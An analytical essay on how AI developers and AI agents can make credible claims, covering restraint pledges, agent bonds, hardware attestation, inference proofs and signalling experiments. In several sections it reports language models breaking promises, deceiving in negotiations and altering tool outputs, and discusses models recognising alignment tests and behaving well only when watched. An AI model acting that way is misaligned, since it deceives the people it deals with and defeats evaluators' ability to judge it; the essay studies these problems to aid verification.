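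On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over it.

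An insincere developer loses nothing by making this proposal if it expects its rivals to refuse. A sincere developer also has good reason to make its restraint depend on theirs. Suppose stopping alone would cost a company 10 in lost business, but stopping with its rivals would cost it only 2. A company that values safety at 5 would stop only as part of an agreement. The proposal will become more informative if the others accept, because OpenAI will then have to comply or back out in public.

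OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring AI's ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies would also do more of their training by reinforcement learning (trial and error). An insincere developer could, for example, make its model much better at hacking while staying above the floor, so it would give up little by accepting the limit.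 Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Publishing the figures was a small, concrete step toward an agreement, though an insincere company could publish false figures unless someone checked them.

The strongest evidence that developers mean what they say is that they have given access to evaluators who can contradict them, as METR already has. The strongest reason for doubt is the power shift problem. So far, the main penalty developers have risked for breaking their word is damage to their reputations. Losing the public's trust might ruin a company today but matter much less to one whose AI had given it an unassailable lead. Access therefore seems to be credible evidence of how a developer behaves while evaluators are present, but it is much weaker evidence of what the developer would do with such a lead.

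### When the cost brings a benefit

A sacrifice is less convincing if it also brings in business. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a broad release and offered it to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defenses first. The restriction limited sales, but it also advertised the model's power.

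Suppose that withholding a model costs a developer 10 in sales and earns it a reputation for caution worth 5. A sincere developer also values preventing harm at 8, so it gains 3 overall by withholding the model. An insincere developer doesn't care about the harm. It would lose 10 and gain only 5, so it releases the model. Now suppose that withholding a dangerous model also brings publicity worth 7 to either developer. The insincere developer would then gain 12 and lose 10, so it withholds the model too.

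Such a benefit doesn't show that the motive was commercial, and withholding the model may make the public safer whatever the motive. But outsiders can't judge Anthropic's intentions from this decision without knowing how much business it gave up and how much it gained, and the company itself may not know.

### Signals that others misread or never see

A signal meant to reassure can also alarm or offend. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could tighten oversight of secret weapons programs that use AI, or change its rules on autonomous weapons. But a rival might conclude that the United States was about to acquire new AI weapons, and might speed up its own program. American statements about "democratic AI" are meant to show a commitment to human rights and privacy, but CSET says they could invite charges of hypocrisy and offend partners who don't share those values. CSET recommends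 that officials practice with allies and competitors to learn how others interpret their signals.

Restraint is hard for outsiders to see, because a company that builds a dangerous model and chooses not to release it looks the same as one that never built it. To get credit for its restraint, the company has to reveal that it built the model, which may encourage rivals to try to match it. Keeping the model secret avoids this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the restraint is real.

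Evaluators can partly solve this problem by seeing the evidence in private, and companies have sometimes allowed this without heavy redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had access to each company's most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

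Rival governments are less likely to give each other such access, and they would need to verify more. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to know both that the American AI systems it could inspect were harmless and that there were no others. To rule out secret systems, the rival might also need to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

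## What could AI agents use to back their claims to one another?

AI agents have begun to pay for services themselves. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, a protocol that since May 2025 has let software buy data, computing and other services over the web. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to hire another company's agent to book hotels. The second agent might make a claim about a fact (it has paid for a room), a capability (it can negotiate in Japanese), an identity (it runs a model that outside evaluators have tested) or an intention (it won't misuse the customer's card). It can make any of these claims without spending anything, and each needs different evidence.

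Some signals that work for people work badly for software. An operator, the person or company that runs an agent, can escape a bad record by renaming the agent. The operator can also run a thousand copies at once, or keep a trusted name while switching to a cheaper model.

The operator usually pays for the agent's signals. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent, and that it faces no meaningful penalty for breaking a contract except termination. A fine can deter an operator, but it deters the agent only if the agent acts as though its operator's money matters.

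Signals that require computation also weaken as AI gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Hash puzzles should weaken more slowly, because better AI models don't speed them up. A deposit of money doesn't weaken this way.

### Bonds and escrow

When an agent books a hotel, it leaves records, so its operator can post a bond that pays out if the records show that the agent broke a rule. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for such bonds in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The operator registers a promise, for example that its agent will email only addresses on a list, and locks money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules.

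Software logs what the agent does with its tools and sends the customer signed fingerprints of the log, which would expose later changes. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim with a smaller deposit. An independent verifier checks the log against the rule, and the contract pays the customer if the agent broke its promise. An operator that doesn't produce the log within three days loses automatically.

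On three sets of test tasks, the system caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when agents recorded permissions and other important details as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation. By the earlier penalty condition, if a cheat gains 100 and keeps it even when caught, the bond must exceed 100 divided by the chance of detection. The chance of detection also depends on how often customers make a claim.

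| Share of violations that customers report | Smallest bond at 63.6% detection | Smallest bond at 79.8% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All | 158 | 126 |
| Half | 315 | 251 |
| One in ten | 1,573 | 1,254 |

A deliberate cheat would look for violations that the rule misses, so these bonds may be too small.

The system also has a false-positive rate of 6.7%, or 7.4% with the better records. With a bond of 158, a customer who filed a baseless claim could expect to win about 10.6. A filing deposit of 12 would make baseless claims unprofitable, but a customer whose agent had broken a rule would still gain by filing. The deposit is therefore also a costly signal, and it works by differential benefit.

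Copying creates a larger problem, because one reserve backs every session. Hua and colleagues require an initial reserve that covers at least one payout, and in their example it covers ten. An operator with ten bonds of 158 in reserve could cheat 1,000 customers at once, gain 100,000 and lose 1,580. Once the reserve ran out, the other claimants would have to wait for the operator to add money. To deter such cheating, the reserve must grow with the number of customers the agent is serving.

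A bond can be informative even if the agent is indifferent to money, because it can show how confident the operator is in its agent. Suppose one operator's agent breaks a rule in 1% of jobs and another's in 10%. If the bond is 158 and 63.6% of violations are detected, the operators lose about 1 and 10 per job on average. If customers pay 3 more for a bonded agent, only the first operator gains by offering the bond, as with the warranties discussed earlier.

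Hua and colleagues also tried 16 claims on a live blockchain network. Their system handles only rules that a program can check, such as "never send money to account 183509", and it assumes that the operator installs the recording software properly. They have good reason not to rely on an agent's own account. An investigation they cite, into a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

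Escrow withholds payment until the agent has done the work. Under ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, the client deposits the fee and an evaluator decides whether to release it to the agent or refund it. The evaluator must be honest and able to judge the work, so escrow replaces some of the trust between client and agent with trust in a third party.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) would replace the evaluator with a program. The program blocks each action, such as booking a hotel for certain nights, unless the agent attaches a valid proof that the contract allows it. It releases the money once the agent proves that it has reached the agreed goal. This works only for goals and limits that the parties can state precisely.

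Other bond proposals are less developed. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing time, but leaves the detailed design to future work. Such a bond would lose value as computing became cheaper. *Resourced Authority* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which proven harm destroys part of the operator's bond. An operator whose agent exceeded its authorized limits would face unlimited liability, which also addresses harms larger than any bond.

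### Names that are expensive to replace

A good record gives an agent something to lose by stealing, but it also leads customers to trust the agent with more money that it could steal. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline model of this conflict, an agent earns a 6% fee on the money it handles and could steal 70% of that money. The table compares all the agent's future fees with its gain from stealing once. It assumes that the agent values each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's, that a new name costs 50, and that the agent's volume of business stays the same. It ignores what the agent might earn under the new name. The last two columns add a stake of 20% of the money the agent handles, which it would lose by stealing and which costs it 2% a period to keep locked up.

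| Money handled per period | Honest | Steals | Honest, with stake | Steals, with stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 56 | 0 |
| 400 | 240 | 230 | 224 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 650 | 560 | 450 |

Without a stake, the agent stays honest while it is small and steals once customers trust it with 1,000. More trust makes stealing relatively more attractive whenever

θ > *f*/(1 − β),

where θ is the share it could steal, *f* is the fee and β is the weight it puts on the next period. Here 0.7 is greater than 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. A more patient agent, with a β of 0.95, would become less tempted as its business grew.

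In the last row, the stake makes honesty more profitable than stealing, but honest agents also have to lock up their money. If locking it up cost 10% a period instead of 2%, an honest agent handling 1,000 would keep only 400, less than the 450 it could get by stealing. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on stakes or accepting assets with few other uses.

Their numerical results also show that stealing generally benefits an agent in fewer situations if the agent must then start again under a new name than if it can keep part of its old reputation. These results come from a model, not from trials with agents.

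An entry fee also makes names expensive. If registering a name costs 50, an honest agent that does 1,000 jobs under one name pays 0.05 per job, while a fraudulent agent that needs a new name after every fraud pays 50 each time. This differential cost separates the two, though a single very profitable fraud would still be worth the fee.

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, includes registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback, and proofs about agents. It gives an agent a lasting identifier but doesn't establish who operates it, and an operator can register as many agents as it likes. Tying each identifier to a verified company would make it harder for operators to escape a bad record, but would exclude those that can't or won't identify themselves.

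Even a permanent name doesn't show what software an agent is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

### Hardware that reports which model is running

Secure hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software a machine is running. The processor keeps the program in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and data it loads, then signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The other agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The report must also be tied to the agent's messages, or an operator could show a report from one machine and reply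 from another.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use secure hardware to protect biometric logins and that cloud companies offer it to customers. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets agents on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other.

Attestation is most useful when combined with outside testing. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, proof of which version is running would let a user check whether third parties evaluated that version. This check is useful because tests of one copy of a piece of software are evidence about every exact copy. Researchers have also used secure hardware to certify a model's performance or safety scores, which lets an operator support a claim about capability without revealing the model.

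An honest operator can produce the report easily, and it is credible because a liar would have to defeat the chip's protections or obtain a signing key to fake it. This makes it close to what biologists call an index. But *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that the receiver must now trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever checks the report. The fingerprint must also include the model itself, but many systems record only how the machine started up.

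### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can establish which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware or revealing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behavior. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. When the provider runs the model, it expresses every step as equations. Checking them all would take as long as running the model, so the proof combines them so that a false calculation would almost certainly fail a few checks at random points.

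Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved that outputs came from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), the proof took 92.5 seconds to make on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Making the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it took 19 seconds.

That is about 0.02 seconds per token. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, though the hardware may not be comparable.

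Sable doesn't hide a model's weights, which anyone could reconstruct after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released in November 2026, keeps the weights hidden. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. On one processor, it handled about 110 tokens a second, at 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary use.

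A proof covers only what its designers put into the equations. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. According to Solberg, it also doesn't check the random sampling that models usually use to choose among likely next words, and a reply that someone cut short passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and where it ends.

Ordinary calculations in AI models give slightly different results on different software, so both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time, so a provider would have to serve that version for the proofs to cover the outputs users receive.

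In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to produce proofs that cover ordinary commercial services, including the instructions a provider hides from users. This would matter to other agents because hidden instructions can change an honest model's behavior. So far, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters has taken 450 seconds.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to compare fingerprints of a model's internal activity. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, which in tests caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the checker needs its own copy of the model.

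These proofs are credible because forging one is practically impossible. The 6.4 cents that an honest provider pays for a Sable proof adds nothing to its credibility. Unlike with hash puzzles, cheaper computing helps here because it lowers honest providers' costs without making forgery feasible.

These methods show where an answer came from, not whether it is true. If the hotel agent's model generates a false statement that a room is available, a perfect proof will confirm only that the model generated it.

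### Opening the code

An agent could let the other party read its program, which can make a promise credible even if the two meet only once. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both keep a deal and 1 each if both cheat, while an agent that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each operator submits a program that reads the other's code, keeps the deal if the two programs are identical, and cheats otherwise. Both then get 3, and an operator that changes its program gets at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

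Two AI agents that can read each other's code could back a promise to cooperate by each running a program that cooperates only if the other's program is identical. Keeping this promise requires no sacrifice, and it helps that the program is easy to copy, because both agents must run it. But the rule is fragile, since even a harmless difference in the code would make both agents cheat. Each agent also needs an attestation or a proof that the program it read is the one that will run.

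A language model's code is short, but its behavior depends on billions of weights, which no one can interpret well enough to predict every action. Sharing the weights lets the other party test a copy as often as it likes, which can support claims about capability. But it also gives away a valuable product and helps an opponent search for messages that would make the agent misbehave.

### Work that is easy to check

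The simplest evidence of capability is a piece of work that is hard to produce and easy to check. An agent that claims to be good at mathematics could prove a new theorem in a form that a computer can verify. One that claims to write good software could write a program that passes the client's secret tests. These samples show a useful skill, unlike a solved hash puzzle.

The sample task has to be new, because an agent could copy an old solution. A weak agent could also hire a strong one to do the task, so the result shows only that the agent can get such work done. That may be enough if the agent will have the same help on the job.

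Falling prices can quickly make a test uninformative. Suppose passing a test is worth 2 and costs a capable agent 0.10 but a weak one 5, because the weak agent needs many attempts or outside help. Only the capable agent takes it. If both costs fall 13-fold in a year, the weak agent can pass for 0.38 and takes the test too. A test that requires 13 times as much work would separate them again, but the client would have to keep making the test harder as prices fall.

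### Explanations with a few facts to check

Agents can also explain their decisions in a form that another agent can partly check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One proposed trades, and the other, a risk manager, approved or rejected them. The trader could attach a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade was within the risk limit. The manager checked the claims in a randomly chosen share of cases.

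The experiment ran 200 trades per setup with each of five random seeds. Among legitimate trades that came close to the limits, the manager approved at most about 9% without explanations and more than 96% with them. The combined payoff rose by 1.48 per trade when the manager checked 30% of the proposals and by 1.40 when it checked none. Much of the improvement probably came from the manager's instructions, which told it to reject borderline trades that lacked such explanations.

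The test of honesty is less convincing. In one version, the trader gained 2 if the manager approved a bad trade and lost 1 if a check exposed it. Bańka and Chudziak's formula implies that, ignoring the small cost of writing, lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is at least two in three. The manager checked only 30% of proposals, yet just 0.4% of the trades it approved were bad. Bańka and Chudziak credit the checks, but the trader seems to have passed up profitable lies, so something other than the penalty probably kept it honest. A trader built to exploit the rules might behave very differently.

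### Why intentions are the hardest to prove

The table shows what each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | Fact | Capability | Identity | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond or escrow | If someone can check it later | If poor work forfeits the money | No | Only while cheating gains less than the expected penalty |
| Lasting name | Past accuracy | Past work | The name, but not the model | Only while future business is worth more than cheating |
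| Hardware attestation | What the machine ran | If the machine also ran a test | Yes | Only through earlier tests of the same model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a model gave an answer | Only through earlier tests of the same model | Yes | Only through earlier tests of the same model |
| Open code or weights | No | By testing a copy | Only with proof that the code is running | For short, readable programs |
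| Work sample | If the answer can be checked | Yes, perhaps with outside help | No | No |

An agent can back a claim about its ability by doing something a weaker agent can't, and a claim about which model it is by showing that model's fingerprint. A claim about its aims is harder to back, because an agent with bad aims can do everything an honest one can until it cheats, including posting the same bond, passing the same tests and building the same record.

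As with governments' promises of restraint, charging a fee doesn't separate honest agents from dishonest ones if the dishonest ones have more to gain. Suppose being hired is worth 20 to an honest booking agent and 10,000 to one that plans to empty the customer's account. The dishonest agent would pay any fee that the honest one would. If theft is detected 63.6% of the time, a bond would have to exceed 15,700 to deter it, and an honest operator might be unable to lock up that much for a job worth 20.

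Earlier tests of a model offer some evidence about its aims, and attestation can show that the agent being hired runs the model that was tested. But the operator may have given the agent different instructions, and a model may behave differently when it has more to gain than it had in the tests.

The client can instead limit what the agent can do, so that its aims matter less. Giving the booking agent a card with a limit of 200 reduces the maximum theft from 10,000 to 200 and the bond needed from more than 15,700 to about 315. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes a stricter method, which blocks every action the contract doesn't allow, whether the agent is careful, hijacked or secretly working for someone else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents get explicit approval from the party they act for when a decision is valuable or irreversible.

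## How do language-model agents send and read signals in experiments?

Bonds and proofs help only if the agents on both sides respond to them sensibly. In 2026, several research groups tested how language models behave in signaling games, mostly by describing a game in a prompt and asking for a move. The models had nothing real to gain or lose. The costs were numbers they were instructed to care about, so the results may not show what would deter the same models elsewhere.

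### Promises that cost nothing

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games for three to five players. Each model read what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its actual move. The researchers asked five times in each situation and took the most common answer. On average, models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations. The rate ranged from 29% for Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B to 68% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

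In one game, each of three players has 5 tokens, and the game multiplies all contributions by 1.5 and shares them equally. If everyone promises all 5 and the other two keep their promises, a player gets 7.5 by contributing all 5 and 10 by contributing nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of situations in this game. A pure payoff maximizer would break promises at the same rate, because it would keep only the promise to contribute nothing, which is one of six possible promises. Qwen3-30B kept every promise. A receiver would therefore learn a great deal from Qwen3-30B's promise and almost nothing from GPT-5's, although promising cost neither model any tokens.

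The researchers wrote the promises themselves, and the prompt told the models to maximize their outcome, so a model may not have treated the promise as its own. Shi and colleagues also found that most models usually broke promises without mentioning it. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the models overlooked the promise.

Models were more reliable in a longer game where they made their own deals. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had players negotiate privately while competing to conquer territory. The researchers compared 82 games, each with one human and three models, to model-only games from the same starting positions. Models kept 70.2% of their agreements and humans 65.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Players met repeatedly, so breaking a deal could lose them help later.

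The models' private reasoning showed that they sent deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more often than the average model, in 31.2% of negotiations, but it also kept a larger share of its agreements (77.7%). A model's record of keeping deals is therefore an imperfect guide to whether its messages are honest. Telling models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%.

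### Exaggeration that a receiver can undo

The closest comparison with a theoretical equilibrium uses Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be *b* points too high. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) collected 39,569 messages from eight models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models typically sent the true number plus *b*, for example 62 when the number was 50 and *b* was 12.

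| *b* | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information conveyed in that equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 53% | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 8 | 3 | 22% | 85% |
| 12 | 2 | 18% | 82% |

The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which often gave answers in an unusable format.

Adding *b* is the best strategy if the receiver takes numbers literally. But the receiver here was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, so it subtracted *b*, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. They still did better than they would have in equilibrium. If *b* is 12 and the sender's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's estimate and the one the sender wants, the loss is 144 with a precise message and averages 496 with the two vague equilibrium messages.

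Precise claims might not stay credible if the senders knew that the receiver was discounting their numbers. The models never learned this, so they couldn't offset the discount the way Sally would.

Telling the models to maximize their payoff or to be honest made hardly any difference, but telling them the number of intervals in the equilibrium did. With that hint, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20 to 99% of messages, while the other four almost never did.

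The reasoning models may have remembered the answer, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. To check this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave them a false hint, an impossible number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true solution in 9 to 35% of messages, but no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false hint, so its earlier success doesn't show that it had worked out the equilibrium.

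Mistakes in the benchmark can also mislead. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made GPT-5.5's precise messages look nearly uninformative. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that calculated the ideal rate of bluffing from the wrong payoffs. In its game, a challenger gains 4 by exposing a bluff and loses 2 by challenging a true claim. In the hybrid equilibrium, a third of the claims open to challenge are therefore bluffs, but the models' play varied widely.

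### Does it matter what the messages say?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. In half of the games, each player sent a free one-sentence message before every round. Players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

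Across 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five, all of which had a cover story about social life or teamwork. Much of the steadying effect came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched back and forth in nearly every round, even in a game where one action was always better.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether message content mattered by replacing the latest message and recalculating the models' choices. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated text reduced it by 7 points, but the same text presented as the partner's message increased it by 8. For Falcon 3, unrelated text had about the same effect as a real message. For the other two models, the latest real message made almost no difference.

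Content therefore clearly mattered for Qwen, but any text, whatever its content, may make some models change their action less often. The study mainly measured how often players changed their action, not whether they did what they had said they would, so it shows little about credibility. It also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

Messages without words can affect choices too. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, played 26,880 games. In some games, they exchanged ten numbers with no agreed meaning. When told to communicate, the models often repeated values from the payoff table. In single-round games, receivers' moves varied with the numbers another agent generated, but not with random numbers the researchers inserted.

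Both players already knew the payoffs, so repeating a payoff was informative only if it pointed to an intended move. The effect on cooperation varied by model. Both players in each game ran on the same model, so they may have understood each other through shared habits that a different model would lack.

A prompt can also supply the meaning of a signal. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could publicly rate one another with a 0 or a 1. When the prompt gave no rule for interpreting the ratings, OpenAI's o4-mini refused to cooperate, reasoning that any benefit to its reputation was uncertain. Agents cooperated at high rates once the prompt stated a shared rule. Experiments like this show that models can use a signaling system, but not that they would develop one on their own.

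### Deciding what to check

Many real messages contain both facts that the receiver can check and claims that it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents MixTalk, a game that uses such messages. The sender knows the facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and pays for each claim it makes. The receiver can pay to check some of the sender's claims, within a budget, before estimating all the facts. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender pays a penalty.

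Five models played one another in tournaments. Models that persuaded well were often poor at judging others' claims, and a model's success depended heavily on its opponent. Senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out, depending on how easy the facts were to check.

Omissions are hard for a receiver to handle because they leave no claim to check. In one example, a sender seeking an insurance payment reported a lab test and emphasized the diagnosis but left out the patient's risk factors. The receiver checked some of the sender's report and treated the missing facts as suspicious, but it drew the wrong conclusion from them and judged the claim too favorably.

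Mahmud and colleagues improved the receivers' play by adding a summary of successful tactics to the receivers' prompts, so at least some of the weakness was not a fixed limit on the models' ability. MixTalk is too complex to solve exactly, so they measured receivers against the best play in the tournament. Even the best receiver may therefore have chosen its checks badly.

### A bond that only liars lose

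*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a costly signal. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost 4 to make and sold for 8, while a bad one cost 2, so passing off a bad product as good earned 6 instead of 4. In one version, sellers could guarantee high quality with a bond of 8. A cheated buyer could pay 1 to claim the bond, leaving the seller with a loss of 2. With a bond, cheating was less profitable than honesty if more than a quarter of cheated buyers claimed it.

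| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and optional bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 357 | 462 |
| Bad products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Honest sellers got the bond back, so cheating fell without honest sellers losing anything. This fits the view that the cost of deception is what matters, but incentives can't fully explain the result. Buyers bought everything on offer, with or without a bond, so a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated without posting one.

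Sellers also cheated in only 13% of sales in the version with ratings alone, although cheating was always profitable. When sellers could exchange messages and the researchers added talk of financial trouble, false sales in that version fell below 10 per run. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the wording or the messages must have mattered. When the added talk was about a price war, bonds made little difference, as there were 8.0 false sales with them and 9.8 without.

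### The missing experiment

Buyers in Lei and colleagues' experiment bought everything, so the results provide little evidence about whether models can interpret a costly signal. There seems to be no published experiment in which signaling costs differ between types of language-model senders and other models must infer a sender's type from its signal. The earlier reinforcement-learning study of the Sir Philip Sidney game doesn't fill this gap, because its receivers couldn't respond to the signal they had just received.

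Researchers could adapt the forint game that Számadó and colleagues ran with students to language-model agents. In one version, a sender would gain 1,200 if the receiver believed it, and the receiver would know what the signal costs each type of sender.

| Version | Cost to an honest sender | Cost to a liar | What the signal reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nothing, because both types gain by sending it |
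| 2 | 200 | 1,500 | The sender's type |
| 3 | 0 | 1,500 | The sender's type |

A receiver that treats sacrifice as proof of honesty would trust the signal most in version 1, while one that works out what a liar would give up to send it would ignore it in version 1 and trust it equally in versions 2 and 3. The receiver must also be free to refuse, like the customers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), who can leave the market instead of hiring one of four competing experts.

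Researchers could make it harder for models to rely on textbook answers by using unfamiliar stories and amounts, avoiding words such as "signal", and including a false hint. They should also test each version in several wordings and pair different models with one another.

### Good behavior during a test

Evaluators also infer a model's type from its behavior when they test whether it is safe. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed none.

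Good behavior is informative only if a badly disposed model would lose something by imitating it. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model of credibility, a badly disposed model that recognizes a test gives up nothing by behaving well, because sabotaging a simulated project achieves nothing. Even if it doesn't recognize the test, it may behave well because it thinks the risk of getting caught is too high. UK AISI acknowledges that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might miss this.

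UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

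A well-disposed model could notice the same clues as a badly disposed one, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, so the 96% figure doesn't establish that the model is badly disposed or that it behaved well because it suspected a test. If the model suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, the suspicion might restrain it there too. To find out how much the suspicion affects behavior, evaluators would have to compare how often it arises in tests and in ordinary use, and how the model behaves with and without it.

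The figure makes good behavior in those cases weaker evidence of a good disposition. Suppose 10 of 100 models are badly disposed, and those 10 misbehave half of the time when they don't suspect a test but never when they do. If none of them suspects a test, 5 of the 95 models that behave well in a single case are badly disposed, or about 5%. If the badly disposed models suspect a test 96% of the time, the share is 9.8%, barely below the original 10%.

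Evaluators could still learn something from many cases. In 100 cases, such a model would fail to suspect a test about four times, and the chance that it would behave well in all four is only 1 in 16. But this assumes that evaluators can tell when a model doesn't suspect a test. A model might suspect one without writing it down, and the cases that arouse no suspicion may also offer little reason to misbehave.

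Good behavior in ordinary use is better evidence when a badly disposed language model would have gained something by misbehaving. Developers could limit the danger by raising the stakes slowly, as in Sobel's model, but a patient language model that expected a much larger opportunity later would still have reason to wait.
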